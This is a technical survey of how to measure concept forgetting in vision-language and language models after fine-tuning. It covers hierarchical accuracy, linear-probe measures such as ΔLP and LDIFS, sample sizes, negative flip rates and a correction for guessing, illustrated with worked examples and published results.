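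Accuracy usually falls as labels get finer. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, gave InternVL3, an open model for images and text, multiple-choice questions about birds. It scored 99.8% on the biological class (bird or insect, for example), 90.8% on the genus and 61.2% on the species. Accuracy fell partly because the wrong options in the species questions were other species of the same genus, which are harder to rule out.

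Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, had 18 open-weight models with up to 38 billion parameters name organisms without any options. On average, the models got 72.5% of phyla right, 38.2% of families, 24.7% of genera and 12.3% of scientific names. The first figure flatters them. Half of the pictures showed chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so answering "Chordata" every time would have scored 50%. One can correct for this with

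corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer. The models' corrected score is 0.45 for phylum. For class, where they got 54.5% right and the baseline is 10%, it is 0.49. After the correction, then, they did slightly better at the finer level.

The format of the question can affect accuracy more than the grain does. The same models gave the right common name 3.9% of the time without answer options and 64.5% of the time with four. An evaluator who used different formats to test the two versions of a model could easily mistake the effect of the format for forgetting.

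Coarse and fine accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In Rayeed and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did worse than the 8-billion one on class (61.5% against 68.0%) but better on scientific names (24.4% against 20.2%). This compares two sizes of a model, but an update could have the same effect.

A model may even get the species right and the family wrong. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, measured this with hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA):

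HCA = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × … × cᵢ_L)

where N is the number of pictures, L is the number of levels, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the model is right about picture *i* at level *j* and 0 if it isn't. A picture therefore counts only if the model is right at every level. On four-option questions about plants, GPT-4o chose the right species for 63% of the pictures but got every level right for only 36%.

Small errors at each level can add up to a large gap like this one. A model that was right 90% of the time at each of six levels, with independent errors, would get all six right for only 53% of pictures. Some of the errors also have nothing to do with vision. When Tan and colleagues gave the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B the names of bird species as text, it placed only 64% of them correctly at every level. Fine-tuning the full model on questions about plants raised its accuracy on plant species from 41.6%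 to 47.7% and its HCA from 17.7% to 29.3%. An evaluator should report accuracy at each level alongside HCA, because a change in HCA doesn't show which levels changed.

An update can also make a model's answers less specific. If the model used to say "beagle" and now says "dog", strict marking counts the new answer as an error even though it is true. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes hierarchical precision and recall instead. As usually defined, precision is the share of the answer's path through the taxonomy that is correct, and recall is the share of the correct path that the answer covers. If the correct path is *animal*, *dog*, *hound*, *beagle*, the answer "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. When recall falls after an update and precision doesn't, the evaluator should ask the model directly about beagles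 before concluding that it can no longer recognise them.

### Sources for the list

The quickest way to get a list is to use the classes of existing datasets. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, which links each meaning of a word to more general ones. An evaluator can follow the links from *beagle* up to *dog* and *animal* and pool the pictures at any level. The links need checking first. Tan and colleagues used only two fairly well-structured parts of ImageNet and then cleaned those up further. Taxonomies are also often incomplete or uneven. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train models to be right at every level, but it assumes that the taxonomy is complete and balanced.

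THINGS is a picture database of 1,854 object concepts drawn from everyday concrete nouns. ConceptNet is a network of common knowledge that links words through relations such as "used for" and "part of", so testers can use it to write questions about what a model infers as well as what it recognises.

None of these lists accounts for what was in a model's training data. To find out how much that matters, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each appeared in several large collections of captioned pictures. They picked out the nouns in the captions, reduced each to its dictionary form and built an index from words to captions. They also ran an image tagger over the pictures, and counted a pair only if both the picture and the caption matched the concept. The image check was worthwhile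 because, in one collection, the picture and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs.

For a concept of several words, they looked for captions that contained all the words. This is a rough method for fine-grained concepts, whose names are often compounds such as "sports car", as *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) points out. A caption about a car outside a sports hall would also match "sports car", and could be ruled out only by checking the picture.

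Udandarao and colleagues found that the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures of it in the training data. Going from 100 pictures to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Over two thirds of the concepts were very rare. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

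An evaluator could use these counts to balance a list by drawing equal numbers of common, fairly common and rare concepts. The counts can't produce the list itself, because the concepts came from test datasets. They were also correlated across collections, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.97, so a public collection can serve as a rough substitute for training data that a developer keeps secret. But the study measured what models knew after pre-training, so we can't infer from it that fine-tuning destroys rare concepts first.

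For a language model, the list should also include skills. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o solve about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks step by step and name the skill it used in each step. GPT-4o gave each skill several names, from broad ones such as "perception" to narrow ones such as "treble clef recognition". The questions that need a given skill form a skill slice. Other models judged 94% of the labels relevant. Three leading models of the time had overall scores within 0.4 percentage points of each other, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

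*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges a benchmark's questions into a tree of abilities. A language model first describes the ability that each question tests, and an embedding model turns each description into a vector. A clustering algorithm then divides the questions into smaller and smaller groups until only single questions are left. Finally, a language model names every group by summarising the abilities below it. On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements right but only 49.1% of those that applied trigonometry to geometry.

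All of these methods start from questions or words that people have already collected. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses SAE latents to look for gaps in benchmarks as well as in models. An evaluator could similarly look for latents that are often active in ordinary use but almost never on the test questions. Each of these may point to a concept missing from the list. Running an SAE on one layer of an eight-billion-parameter model typically adds only a few percent to the computation. The grain of a list built this way still depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary.

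### A rule for choosing the grain

Most of these sources offer concepts at several levels, so the evaluator has to decide which level to report. A reasonable rule is to report the broadest concepts whose members improve or worsen together under the update, and to use narrower ones wherever a decision depends on a finer distinction. For example, if scores drop ten points for every breed of dog, a single result for *dog* is enough. If they drop sharply for beagles but not for poodles, the breeds need separate results because the average is inaccurate for both.

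Zeng and colleagues use a similar rule to find a model's weak spots. They report an ability as weak if the model's accuracy on it is significantly below a chosen threshold and the same is true of every direct subgroup with enough questions. If a model does badly at algebra but well at the four basic operations, the search moves down to algebra's subgroups and may report abstract algebra instead. To judge an update, one can apply the rule to the change in accuracy between the old and new models instead of the accuracy of a single model.

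The rule fails if the evaluator can divide a concept after seeing the results. Anyone could then sort the beagle pictures into those the new model gets right and those it gets wrong, and the two groups would not have moved together. Every concept could be split this way, so none could be reported whole. The evaluator therefore has to fix the possible divisions before testing the new model, using a taxonomy or properties such as age and lighting. It is also wise to choose the grain on half of the pictures and measure the losses on the other half. Otherwise, a concept may look damaged only because the new model did badly on its pictures by chance.

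### When "dog" survives and two breeds don't

Suppose an evaluator has 200 pictures of each of 12 breeds. Both versions of a model have to decide whether each picture shows a dog and which of the 12 breeds it is. These are invented results:

| What is scored | Pictures | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or not, all breeds | 2,400 | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Breed, all breeds | 2,400 | 89% | 83% | −6 |
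| Breed, four terriers | 800 | 89% | 90% | +1 |
| Breed, four hounds | 800 | 89% | 79% | −10 |
| Beagle | 200 | 90% | 46% | −44 |
| Other three hounds | 600 | 89% | 90% | +1 |
| Breed, four working dogs | 800 | 90% | 81% | −9 |
| Boxer | 200 | 88% | 50% | −38 |
| Other three working dogs | 600 | 90% | 91% | +1 |

The model recognises dogs as well as it ever did, but its overall accuracy on breeds has fallen by six points. Accuracy has collapsed on two breeds and barely changed on the rest. Seen alone, the overall figure could be mistaken for a mild general decline.

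To apply the rule, the evaluator starts with all dogs and finds that the scores for terriers, hounds and working dogs changed by different amounts. If no terrier breed's score changed by more than two points, *terrier* can stay as one concept. But the evaluator has to separate beagles from the other hounds and boxers from the other working dogs. The results should still include the 98% for *dog*, because some users don't need a finer breakdown.

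Even this may not describe the damage correctly. If the model now mistakes most beagles for boxers and most boxers for beagles, it has lost the distinction between the two breeds, but no branch of the tree contains just those two. The evaluator should therefore also tabulate which breeds the model mistakes for which.

The part of the rule about decisions applies before there are any results. If a town requires a licence for one breed of terrier and wants to use the model to enforce this, it needs to test that breed separately, even if results for the different terrier breeds have closely tracked each other in the past.

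### What a finer list costs

Testing finer concepts leaves fewer questions for each one. Moayeri and colleagues got about 128,000 distinct skill names from GPT-4o, but only 278 of the slices (sets of questions that share a skill) contained at least 100 questions. They point out that accuracy estimates are more reliable for coarser skills, which have larger slices.

Finer labels are also more likely to be wrong. Rosch and colleagues' students generally couldn't identify plants and animals any more finely than *tree* or *fish*, so an evaluator can't rely on untrained people to label species. Expert databases have problems too. Rayeed and colleagues found Swedish, Danish and Norwegian names among the common names in theirs, and some species have more than one scientific name (a cougar can be *Puma concolor* or *Felis concolor*). They had to translate the names and accept synonyms to avoid marking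 correct answers wrong. Wrong labels can also make a loss look smaller than it is. If a tenth of the "beagle" pictures show other dogs on which the model's results haven't changed, a 40-point fall on real beagles will look like a 36-point one.

Testing more concepts also produces more false alarms. If an evaluator tests 1,000 concepts that haven't changed and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about 50 will seem to have changed. Zeng and colleagues don't correct their tests for this and leave users to allow for it when they set the threshold.

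The number of questions needed for each concept depends on how small a loss the evaluator wants to detect. If both versions answer the same questions, it is roughly

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × f / d²

where *d* is the drop in accuracy and *f* is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The two z's depend on the risks the evaluator accepts. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, they are 1.96 and 0.84.

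Suppose 12% of the answers change from right to wrong and 2% change from wrong to right. Then *d* is 0.10, *f* is 0.14, and the evaluator needs about 110 pictures. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, testing the two versions on different pictures would take nearly 200 pictures for each version. Smaller losses take more pictures to detect. A five-point drop in which 2% of answers change from wrong to right needs about 280 pictures for each concept.

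A simple way to limit false alarms is to divide the 5% by the number of concepts. For the ten-point drop, this gives:

| Concepts tested | Pictures per concept | Total pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 100 | 262 | 26,200 |
| 1,000 | 336 | 336,000 |

The correction only triples the number of pictures needed per concept, even with 1,000 concepts. Most of the effort goes into collecting pictures for every concept. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, which is enough to detect a drop of roughly 20 points in one class but too few to detect a 10-point drop, even without the correction.

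Collapses take far fewer pictures to detect. In the example, the model's accuracy on beagles fell by 44 points. If 2% of the answers improved, about 20 pictures would have been enough to detect this, or 35 with a correction for 12 breeds, though the formula is less accurate for such small numbers. An evaluator could therefore start with about 50 pictures of each breed and collect more only for breeds whose accuracy seems to have changed differently from the rest, or that matter for a decision. The model has to name the breeds even in this first round, because no number of pictures would reveal the damage if it only had to recognise dogs.

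## Measuring forgetting by accuracy on other tasks

In 2023, Mukhoti and colleagues made the first measurement of concept forgetting. They fine-tuned CLIP on one dataset and then checked how well it still handled others. They gave each dataset a single score, which is much coarser than testing dog breeds separately. Researchers still use their measure.

### A new probe for each version of the model

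The procedure needs an image encoder and two datasets. Suppose these are EuroSAT, with its ten types of landscape, and RESISC45, another collection of pictures taken from above, with 45 classes. The researcher trains a linear probe on the original encoder's representations of the RESISC45 training pictures and scores it on the test pictures. With CLIP, it gets 91.86% right. The researcher then fine-tunes the encoder on EuroSAT, freezes it, trains a new probe on the same RESISC45 training pictures and scores that one on the same test pictures. It gets 89.70%. The measure is the difference:

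ΔLP = A(fine-tuned encoder, D) − A(original encoder, D)

where A is the accuracy of a linear probe and D is the second dataset. Here ΔLP is 89.70 − 91.86 = −2.16 percentage points. Mukhoti and colleagues count a negative value as concept forgetting and a positive one as a gain in knowledge.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) had already used this difference, under the name "representation forgetting", for networks that learn a sequence of tasks. It tested the networks on earlier tasks in the sequence. Mukhoti and colleagues applied the idea to foundation models, where the user chooses which datasets to test.

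CLIP's zero-shot accuracy can fall after fine-tuning even if the image encoder still separates the classes. Zero-shot classification needs no probe, but it depends on the image and text encoders being aligned, and fine-tuning often changes only the image encoder. Suppose the vector for the word "beagle" is (1, 0) and the one for "boxer" is (0, 1), while beagle pictures lie near (0.9, 0.3) and boxer pictures near (0.3, 0.9). Each picture is closest to the right name. Fine-tuning then rotates all the picture vectors by 90 degrees, to about (−0.3, 0.9) for beagles and (−0.9, 0.3) for boxers. Both groups are now closer to "boxer", so zero-shot classification gets every beagle wrong. But beagles and boxers are as far apart as before, and a new probe could still separate them perfectly.

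The experiments showed something like this. After standard fine-tuning on EuroSAT, zero-shot accuracy on RESISC45 fell by 28.44 points, while probe accuracy fell by only 2.16. Zero-shot accuracy can also exaggerate a gain. Fine-tuning on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, raised zero-shot accuracy on handwritten digits by 38.35 points, but probe accuracy was about 98.6% both before and after. The original encoder already separated the digits, and fine-tuning presumably only moved their image embeddings closer to the text embeddings of their names.

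Even without fine-tuning, a test that matches pictures with text can miss information that an encoder represents. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that linear probes on CLIP's image vectors can identify which object has which attribute, such as which of two objects is red. CLIP tends to lose this information when it compares the picture with a sentence.

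### Six fine-tuning methods on ten datasets

Mukhoti and colleagues mainly used CLIP ViT-B/32, whose image encoder is a transformer that splits each image into 49 square patches. Their ten datasets covered cars, textures, German traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), overhead images (EuroSAT and RESISC45), and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet).

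They compared six fine-tuning methods. In the standard one, they put a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, initialized its weights from the class names, and trained the classifier and encoder together. In the second, they trained the classifier alone first, as a probe, before training both. Two more added a penalty called L2SP to these methods, and the last two also trained the text encoder. After each run, they averaged ΔLP over the other datasets, usually eight because they left out ImageNet.

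After standard fine-tuning on SVHN, the model read 97.3% of house numbers correctly but lost an average of 11.12 points on the other eight datasets. The average loss was 5.72 points after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, and much smaller after fine-tuning on cars (1.56) or ImageNet (1.26).

Larger models forgot less when Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ImageNet and averaged ΔLP over five other datasets. With the standard method, CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 2.92 points and the larger ViT-L/14 lost 2.33. The smaller DINOv2 lost 2.71 points and the larger lost 1.92. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, the losses were 5.10 and 4.26. The trend is consistent, but each difference is under a point and all come from one fine-tuning dataset. Size also mattered less than the kind of model. The larger masked autoencoder lost more than the smaller CLIP, perhaps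 because it was pre-trained on 1.3 million pictures rather than 400 million. The researchers couldn't tell whether the amount of data or the pre-training method was responsible.

### Staying close in weights or in features

L2SP, which dates from 2018, discourages the encoder's weights from moving far during fine-tuning:

loss = classification loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ is the encoder's current weights, θ₀ is its original weights, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Moving one weight from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.04λ to the loss. Of the six methods, L2SP with a classifier trained in advance generally caused the least forgetting. The model also learned less, reaching 95.0% accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 98.5% under standard fine-tuning.

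The distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently two networks behave, because later layers can cancel out a change in earlier ones. In a small study of CLIP, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026), fine-tuning only the last block of the image encoder on EuroSAT changed the encoder's weights more than fine-tuning all of it at a lower learning rate. Yet the model with only the last block fine-tuned kept 83.8% of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.3% for the fully fine-tuned encoder.

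Mukhoti and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty on changes in the features (here, the encoder's activations) instead of the weights. They call it LDIFS, for ℓ₂ distance in feature space:

d = average over the fine-tuning pictures *x* of ‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀(*x*)‖²

loss = classification loss + λd

Φ(*x*) is a list of the current encoder's activations for picture *x*, and Φ₀(*x*) is the same list from the original encoder. The researchers record activations at five points in the encoder, scale the vector of activations from each point to length 1, and join the five vectors. Each point supplies 768 numbers for each of the 49 patches and 768 for the picture as a whole, so the list has 192,000 entries. Suppose the old and new activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99 at every point. Each point then contributes 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02 to *d*, so the five points give *d* = 0.1. With λ = 10, the value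 the researchers used, the penalty is 1.

The method needs only the fine-tuning images and a copy of the original encoder. When the researchers applied the penalty to satellite images, the features of traffic signs and CIFAR images also stayed close to their original values, although the fine-tuning data included neither.

A version that used only the last layer's features worked much less well, even though the probes in these experiments read only the encoder's final output. The penalty applies only to satellite pictures, and the earlier layers can change a good deal while still producing the old output for those pictures. The changed layers may then produce a quite different output for a picture of a car. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, since the full list of features drifted in the last-layer version. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers can encode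 concepts too.

These are some of the average changes in probe accuracy on other datasets, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuned on | Standard | Classifier trained first | The same with L2SP | The same with LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | −11.12 | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| MNIST | −8.76 | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| GTSRB | −5.90 | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| EuroSAT | −5.72 | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
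| Cars | −1.56 | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet | −1.26 | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

LDIFS had the best average for eight of the ten fine-tuning datasets, and it learned the new tasks about as well as the other methods did. But comparing it with standard fine-tuning overstates the effect of the penalty. Training the classifier first accounts for 2.39 of the 10.83 points between the two methods after fine-tuning on SVHN, and for most of the difference after fine-tuning on traffic signs.

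Mukhoti and colleagues also take their results as a sign that the order of tasks matters. With LDIFS, fine-tuning on EuroSAT (satellite pictures) raised accuracy on SVHN (house numbers) by 3.03 points, but fine-tuning on SVHN lowered accuracy on EuroSAT by 0.78 points. However, the original probe's accuracy was about 65.5% on SVHN and 95.5% on EuroSAT, so accuracy on EuroSAT had little room to rise. The asymmetry also depends on the method. Under standard fine-tuning, training on either dataset lowered accuracy on the other by a similar amount (5.12 and 5.70 points).

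A model that is updated several times needs a different baseline. Mukhoti and colleagues compare the latest version with whichever earlier version did best on the dataset, so that a skill gained in one update and lost in the next counts as forgotten. They fine-tuned CLIP on SVHN, then CIFAR-10, then RESISC45. By this measure, CLIP lost 7.13 points on SVHN with standard fine-tuning and 0.41 with LDIFS.

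### Later tests of distance

Feature distance is also an imperfect guide. *Proxy-FDA* reports an average ΔLP of +1.54 on the same ten datasets, compared with +0.86 for LDIFS. When fine-tuning on EuroSAT, its method moved the features further than LDIFS did but caused less forgetting. The method finds each picture's nearest neighbours in the original feature space and penalises the new encoder for separating them. A probe depends on how the pictures lie relative to each other. If every picture moved by the same amount in the same direction, the distance could be large, but a new probe would do just as well as the old one.

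Robotics researchers have adopted similar penalties. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), standard training of a robot model reduced the similarity between its old and new representations of text to 0.34, on a scale where 1 means no change. Anchoring the representations to the originals kept the similarity at 0.91.

Some researchers hope to predict forgetting without testing old tasks. Xia ranked the models from 48 fine-tuning runs by how much they forgot. The similarity between the old and new representations predicted this ranking with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for weight change, but there were too few distinct set-ups to be confident that the difference is real. Xia also measured forgetting by zero-shot accuracy, so some of the apparent forgetting may be the image and text encoders becoming misaligned.

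Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, instead measured how far the new model's output probabilities had moved from the original's on the new task. This accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in language models. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 in its own language models, or about 27% of the variation. Even a perfect predictor of this kind would estimate only total forgetting, so an evaluator who cares about beagles would still have to test the model on them.

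### From a dataset to a concept

Averages over datasets can hide large changes in opposite directions. Standard fine-tuning on traffic signs lowered accuracy on other datasets by 5.90 points on average, but that average includes a loss of 19.81 points on CIFAR-100 and a gain of 16.81 on house numbers (SVHN), perhaps because many traffic signs contain digits. After fine-tuning on SVHN with LDIFS, accuracy fell on five of the eight other datasets, but the average fell by only 0.29 points because a gain of 6.23 points on traffic signs offset most of the net loss on the rest. Without traffic signs, the average would have fallen by 1.22 points.

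The same problem exists inside each dataset, since the loss of 19.81 points doesn't show which of CIFAR-100's classes the model got worse at. To find out, an evaluator has to count losses by question and by class.

A probe may also get a class right without detecting the concept in its name. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP often labels pictures with railway tracks as trains, whatever object they show. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for pictures with and without a named part. The pictures without the part scored higher in 40–50% of the comparisons.

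These two studies concern CLIP's matching of pictures with text, but linear classifiers can rely even more on misleading cues. *From What to How* (2025) trained a linear classifier on the representations of a CLIP-type model for skin lesions. Adding red to the pictures lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, so it had been treating red as a sign that a lesion was not a melanoma. In tests on ordinary photographs, linear classifiers were more easily misled by such cues than text matching was, though they coped better with ambiguous names. If an update destroyed a model's information about lesion shape but left its information about colour intact, ΔLP might barely change.

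High probe accuracy after an update is weak evidence of retention if a probe could have done nearly as well on a model that never had the concept. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 without one of the ten classes, and a new probe on that network still recognised about 45% of the pictures from the missing class. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) followed a network through a series of tasks and found that probe accuracy on one task soon fell back to its level before the network trained on that task. An evaluator should therefore measure probe accuracy on a comparable network that never learned the concept, as well as on the model before the update. If a probe scores 60% on the comparable network, a fall from 90% to 75% after the update removes half of the accuracy gained by learning the concept.

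Training a new probe also hides damage to the model's own readout, the part that turns representations into answers. People who use CLIP by typing in class names lose 28.44 points of accuracy on RESISC45, even though the probe lost only 2.16. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports more extreme cases, in which a network never gave the right answer for a class but a new probe could still recognise it well. Conversely, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found that fine-tuning made a model better at answering questions about diagrams while probe accuracy stayed largely unchanged. The model most likely learned to use information it already had, although, as the paper notes, the probes may have missed some changes.

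A stricter probe would reduce this problem. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* trains its probe only on sequences built from rules that the fine-tuning data kept, then tests it on sequences that use a deleted rule. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents both kinds of sequence in the same way. Similarly, an evaluator could train a probe for *dog* on breeds that appear in the fine-tuning data and test it on breeds that don't. A failure would show that the model no longer represents the two groups of breeds in the same way, but not whether the information was gone.

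Finally, a probe can only reveal damage to what is in the chosen dataset. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, and ran linear probes on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 79.88% to 77.48% with standard fine-tuning, but rose to 82.13% when the model's visual features were also aligned with those of a separate image model. Judged by this probe, the aligned model had lost nothing. But when it had to put a carrot on the board showing a named traffic sign, it succeeded 28% of the time, about the same as without the alignment. Prismatic, the model from which OpenVLA was built, had picked out the right sign 48% of the time when asked where it was. Prismatic only had to answer a question, but the same comparison showed no loss on colours, so the difference between the tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

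Mukhoti and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint that they tested only a few datasets. They argue that nobody can list everything a foundation model knows, so researchers need "poking and probing mechanisms" for smaller domains that matter to them. This justifies testing a sample, which users can choose to suit their purpose, but not treating the average over that sample as a measure of how many concepts survived. Someone who needs a model to recognise traffic signs after fine-tuning on EuroSAT with LDIFS will learn more from the gain of 1.98 points on GTSRB than from the average gain of 1.32, but should still check the stop sign separately.

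## Counting losses by question and by concept

Suppose an evaluator gives a language model 400 multiple-choice questions with four options each, ten on each of 40 concepts. The model gets 320 right both before and after an update, so its accuracy stays at 80%. But the evaluator has kept the individual answers, and finds that the model now gets 60 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 60 right that it used to get wrong. On three of the concepts, its score has fallen from nine out of ten to two.

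| | Questions | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three damaged concepts | 30 | 27 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Other 37 concepts | 370 | 293 | 39 | 60 | 314 |
| All | 400 | 320 | 60 | 60 | 320 |

The other 37 concepts rose from 79% to 85% on average, just enough to offset the collapse of the three in the overall score. Chance is unlikely to explain that collapse. If the 60 losses had fallen at random among the 320 right answers, a concept with nine right answers would have had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing seven or more. However, ten questions per concept would be far too few to detect a small loss.

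*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy before and after a change doesn't determine how many correct answers it has lost, because newly correct answers can offset the losses. A model that scores 80% on the same 100 questions both times could have lost anywhere from none to 20 of its 80 correct answers.

### Flips in real updates

Researchers call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that flip this way, which is 60/400, or 15%, in the example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old model got right, which gives 60/320, or 18.75%. Both papers call the result the negative flip rate, so anyone comparing two reports has to check the denominators.

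Sheng and Lu studied updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 named the howler monkey. The old models solved between 43 and 125 of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, and the new ones failed between 10 and 17 of the tasks their predecessors had solved. The researchers always took each model's most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain these new errors. They also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, which many users would leave on.

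They then tried to predict which answers would flip, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. No signal was best for every kind of task or every update. The flips were also not limited to questions on which the old model had been unsure. An evaluator who wants to know which answers an update has made wrong therefore has to ask the questions again. This is necessary even when the average changes little, because *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates that improved performance only slightly.

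### Four outcomes and a correction for guessing

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, turned flips into a measure of forgetting. They sort questions into four outcomes:

| Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Retention |
| Right | Wrong | Forgetting |
| Wrong | Right | Backward transfer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Non-acquisition |

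Forgetting (F) and backward transfer (BT) are shares of all N questions:

F = (number right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (number wrong before and right after) / N

Both are 15% in the example.

Some flips come from guessing. Two models that know nothing and guess on yes-or-no questions would produce an F of 25%, because the first is right and the second wrong on about a quarter of them. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. For every *k* − 1 wrong guesses there should then be one lucky guess, so a model with accuracy *a* gets a share (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of all questions right by luck. At 80% accuracy with four options, that is 0.2/3, or 6.7%. The correction subtracts the flips one would expect from luck:

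F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

F_true = F − F_chance, or zero if the result is negative

For backward transfer, the lucky guess comes after the update, so BT_chance is (1 − a_before) × (1 − a_after)/(*k* − 1).

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and the model gains no new correct answers. F is 10% and F_chance is 6.7% × 30% = 2%, which leaves an F_true of 8%. The paper uses the same example but gives F_true as about 6%, which doesn't match its formula. The error remains in the version published at ICLR 2026. In the example with 400 questions, F_chance is 1.3%, or about five questions, and F_true is 13.7%, or about 55.

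That correction is probably too small. The formula assumes that a wrong answer after the update is unrelated to a guess before it, but a model that had to guess before will often have to guess again. Take a model that knows 73.3% of the answers, guesses the other 26.7%, and learns and forgets nothing. If it guesses afresh each time, it will get a quarter of the guessed questions right before the update, and three quarters of that quarter wrong afterwards. That is 5% of all questions, or 20 out of 400. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, so it would give 3.7% forgetting for a model that has forgotten nothing. In practice, models often repeat the same guess, which makes this error smaller. A model that has forgotten an answer will also sometimes guess it, which makes measured forgetting too low.

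As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran each model with at least three random seeds and calculated forgetting from only those questions where two runs agreed, both before and after training. The results correlated closely with the corrected figures, which is good evidence that the correction ranks tests properly but doesn't establish that the correction is the right size.

Repeated runs can also show whether a single flip is real. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where it is the standard test of whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. One asks the same question many times before and after the update, then divides the change in accuracy by its standard error. A ratio above 1.96 counts as a reliable change. With the usual standard error for two proportions, a fall from nine right answers in ten runs to seven gives a ratio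 of about 1.2, so the fall could easily be noise, while a fall from nine to three gives 3.5.

A model can't forget what it never knew, so the correction also sets a ceiling on forgetting:

F_max = (k × a_before − 1)/(k − 1)

This is 73.3% in the example, so the model has lost 13.7/73.3, or 19%, of what it knew. The ceiling can be very low. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) applied the same kind of correction to a model that works with both text and images, and attributed only about a third of its accuracy on MMLU, a broad four-option exam, to knowledge. By the formula, that implies an accuracy of about 33%, with 11 points from knowledge and 22 from luck. A steady MMLU score after an update is weak evidence that such a model has retained its knowledge, because it had little to lose.

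### Forgetting by type of training and subject

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 combinations of a model and a further round of training. The main text mentions 12 benchmarks, but an appendix lists 18. The researchers divided the benchmarks into almost 100 smaller tests. They call forgetting low if it is under 10% of all questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that.

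They covered several types of training. Some developers continue pre-training on a specialised collection of text, such as computer code. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem in writing before answering. These are the corrected totals for models of similar size, in percent of all questions:

| Further training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
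|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
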